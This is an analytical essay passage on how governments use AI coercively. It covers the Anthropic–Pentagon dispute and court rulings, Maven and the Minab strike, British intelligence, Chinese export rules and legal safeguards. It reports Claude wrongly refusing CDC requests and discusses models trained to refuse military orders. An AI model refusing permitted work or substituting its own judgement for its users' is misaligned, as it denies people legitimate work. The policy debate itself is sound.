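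Physical force still needs people, as Lian pointed out about China. Armed drones have reduced the number of soldiers who must be near a target, but no government yet polices a city with machines.

Human reluctance has also been a weaker check than the argument suggests. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first. In Rwanda, hundreds of thousands of civilians faced prosecution for taking part in the genocide. The soldiers and police in Leipzig, by contrast, faced people much like themselves. The need for human helpers has probably protected majorities better than despised minorities, so removing that need would make the most difference to people who now feel safe.

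A ruler who relied on machines would still depend on the engineers who maintain them. A few hundred engineers are easier to bribe or threaten than an army, but each can do more damage by refusing. Engineers also do not always side with their employers. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the US government.

Developers could also train models to refuse certain orders, as a conscientious officer might. One drawback is that models sometimes refuse requests they should accept. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, rejected some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Another drawback is that a government may regard such training as a threat.

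### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts, records that the department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

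That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without supervision, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

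On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that invoking the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

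Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the armed forces. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

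The disputed limits were only written terms, and Anthropic had to rely on the department to honor them. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, block a forbidden use, or switch off a model it had delivered. Lundbeck had been in a similar position when it sold execution drugs through wholesalers, but it could change its distributors.

### Two rulings on the same refusal

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

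In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law behind the designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and the government had by then backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into models already in use.

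On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a broader law from 2018, which the majority read as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stopped working as the customer needed, even with good intentions. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

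The two courts were partly thinking about different versions of Claude. Lin considered the one already on the department's computers, which Anthropic could not alter. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington opinion, was also concerned with future versions. At the hearing in May he said that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department will need new models as the technology improves, and Anthropic decides in training how each one behaves. Katsas's concern was reasonable because, although the department tests each new model before using it and could reject one that refused too much, no test can cover every order a soldier might give in a war.

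Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", she took it to mean deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. Henderson's reading fits the surrounding text better, but the majority's takes more account of how much a customer comes to depend on whoever trains its models. Under the majority's reading, a developer could also face exclusion for training a model to refuse some military orders in an attempt to replace the check that reluctant soldiers provide.

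Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government.

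The department has been replacing Claude, which even Lin accepted it was free to do. MeriTalk reported that Michael said in June the change was about two-thirds complete. A government lawyer gave 30 September as the target for finishing, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. By the substitution test, Anthropic's refusal created months of work for the department but probably did little to limit what it could do with AI.

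Refusing cost Anthropic much more than it cost the suppliers of execution drugs. When Pfizer refused American states, they looked for other sellers but did not try to stop other companies from dealing with Pfizer. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same treatment. If other companies believe that, fewer will refuse, and outsiders will never hear about the limits they decided not to ask for.

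### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's Claude but gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, Palantir's system for combining satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the system helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

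Maven had already continued after one supplier withdrew. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to search drone video with software, and Google was one of the contractors. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company let its contract lapse in 2019. Palantir became the main supplier.

One strike in the Iran war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the strike, The Next Web reported.

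These explanations could all be partly right. If an old record listed the school as a military building, it would have misled a human planner as easily as a program. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used faulty maps and databases, and three people died. AI could still have made such a mistake more likely by speeding up the work. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the checking, but each additional target leaves them less time to notice that a building is now a school. A fair judgement would require comparing the rate of mistakes per strike with and without the system, and the Pentagon has not published the figures needed to do that.

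Amodei's uncertainty also suggests a weakness in supplier limits, because a company that cannot find out whether its product helped select a school as a target cannot enforce a rule about autonomous weapons.

Military demand for AI did not depend on the Iran war. Maven was almost nine years old when the war began, and Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause seven weeks earlier. In 1915, by contrast, generals turned to gas after the front had stopped moving. The Iran war did strengthen the government's position in court. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

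### British intelligence agencies

Outsiders know much less about what intelligence agencies do with AI. Privacy International investigated Britain's agencies in 2026, using leaked documents, official statements and tender notices. The group thinks the agencies probably use AI to map relationships, analyse the sentiment of what people write, predict movements and identify targets.

In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find important information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for dual-use technologies, which may include AI. None of this establishes that an agency has used AI coercively. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether an agency uses AI only for non-threatening work, such as summarising foreign newspapers, or also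 for threatening work, such as ranking people for detention.

Privacy International's conclusion that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails" is somewhat too strong. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve most warrants for interception and bulk collection, and the commissioners' office inspects the agencies. But these safeguards deal mainly with how agencies obtain and examine data, and much less with what software may infer from it. In 2024 Parliament also loosened the rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Records that are harmless individually may become revealing when a model combines them.

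Exempting national security from AI rules, as the EU's AI Act does, matters more with general-purpose models than it did with cameras. People can photograph a camera on a street corner and ask who put it there, but they have no comparable way to discover that an agency has asked a model a new question about data the agency already held.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The ministry said companies could still export most AI technology freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the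 listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft would require permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It would also exempt technology that is already public, much as the American rules of 2000 largely did for published encryption code. A foreign police force could therefore download an existing open Chinese model or rent access to a closed one. These rules look better suited to protecting China's technical position than to preventing repression. Given who already buys Chinese surveillance AI, officials seem unlikely to start refusing customers on human rights grounds.

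The treatment of future open-source exports may matter more. They would still need licenses, though the process would be simplified. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing could restore part of a chokepoint that open publication has weakened, and would then decide who benefited.

### How far historical comparisons help

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, suggested that controls on AI might come to resemble those on cryptography. That was a good guess about published models, which spread across borders as easily as published ciphers did. It fits the leading closed models less well, because training one takes a data centre full of scarce chips, while a student in the 1990s could write a strong cipher on a home computer.

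Commercial demand also works differently for AI than it did for encryption. Banks and shops wanted encryption for secure payments, and the same encryption protected their customers from the police. Companies that sell general-purpose AI want as many buyers as possible, including police forces, so a growing AI market would not protect protesters the way the market for secure payments did.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international arrangements covering nuclear energy, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports. It recommends strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with change, and shared benefits that give countries a reason to join. On verification, it contrasts the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors, with the biological weapons treaty, which does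 not.

Their own cases suggest that inspections are less reliable than this contrast implies. An Iranian opposition group, rather than international inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia halted inspections under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Wasil and colleagues also studied only agreements that governments reached, so their cases cannot explain why governments failed to reach others. Vaynman and Volpe's wider survey included those failures, which is one reason they are more pessimistic about AI.

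The nuclear comparison is the most popular. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are not closely alike, because it can provide concepts such as deterrence, draw attention to past failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

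The Baruch Plan is one such warning. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This is a serious concern for anyone who hopes to turn American chip controls into a treaty with China.

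Hatz's defence is almost too generous, though. If similarities between AI and nuclear technology provide a model and differences provide a warning, no comparison could fail. A more useful test is whether a comparison leads to wrong predictions, and comparing chips to uranium can. Each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. A government that controlled every chip factory still could not recall a published model. It would keep some influence over large-scale use, because running a model for millions of people takes many chips.

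Nuclear and chemical treaties are a poor guide to domestic coercion. Rival states have little reason to inspect the software a government uses on its own citizens, just as they had little reason to inspect its tear gas. Weimar radio and the American databases that began at airports are closer precedents, since both passed to governments with other aims.

### Contract terms, warrants and other limits

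A company can put limits in its contracts without waiting for a legislature, as Anthropic did. Hegseth objected that this lets unelected executives veto military decisions. The objection is serious even for people who agree with Anthropic's limits, because another company may set worse conditions and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Congress could address this by writing similar limits into law. Until then, a contract may contain the only explicit ban on a particular use. But a supplier that cannot see how its model is used must trust the customer to comply.

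Purchasing rules can change the terms for many suppliers at once. Hegseth's order of January 2026 did so by removing restrictions. A different secretary could use the same power to impose them, but a later one could remove them again. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is also internal policy that a secretary can rewrite. A statute would last longer, but a rule about purchases fits general-purpose AI badly, because an agency that buys a model to draft letters could use the same model to compile a list of protesters.

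The law could instead require police to get a warrant before asking a model to build a profile of someone from many separate records, even if they held each record lawfully. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history because such records reveal so much about a person's life. Investigators can fairly reply that detectives have always compiled files on suspects, and that there is no exact line between summarising a case file and profiling. A limit on the number of databases or people in one search would be clearer, but it would sometimes block a reasonable search for a missing child.

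Audits depend on records, and some already exist. Most of what the public knows about federal use of Flock's cameras comes from Flock's search logs. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for each request. Anthropic cannot read these scores, but an inspector with a security clearance could. It is harder to find an inspector whom the government cannot dismiss. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments. An auditor who answered to Congress or a court would be safer from dismissal. Secrecy rules might still keep the findings from the public, and any audit comes after the harm.

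Governments could also restrict the data that agencies feed into their models. American agencies can buy people's location histories from data brokers without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to end this, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Montana adopted a similar state law in 2025.

Police argue that it makes little sense to deny them data that any advertiser or foreign spy can buy. They have a point about foreign spies, which is a reason to restrict the brokers as well, but police can use the data to arrest people and advertisers cannot. A ban on buying data would still let agencies use everything they collect themselves, including border photographs, visa files and tax records, so it would need to come with limits on how agencies share those records with one another.
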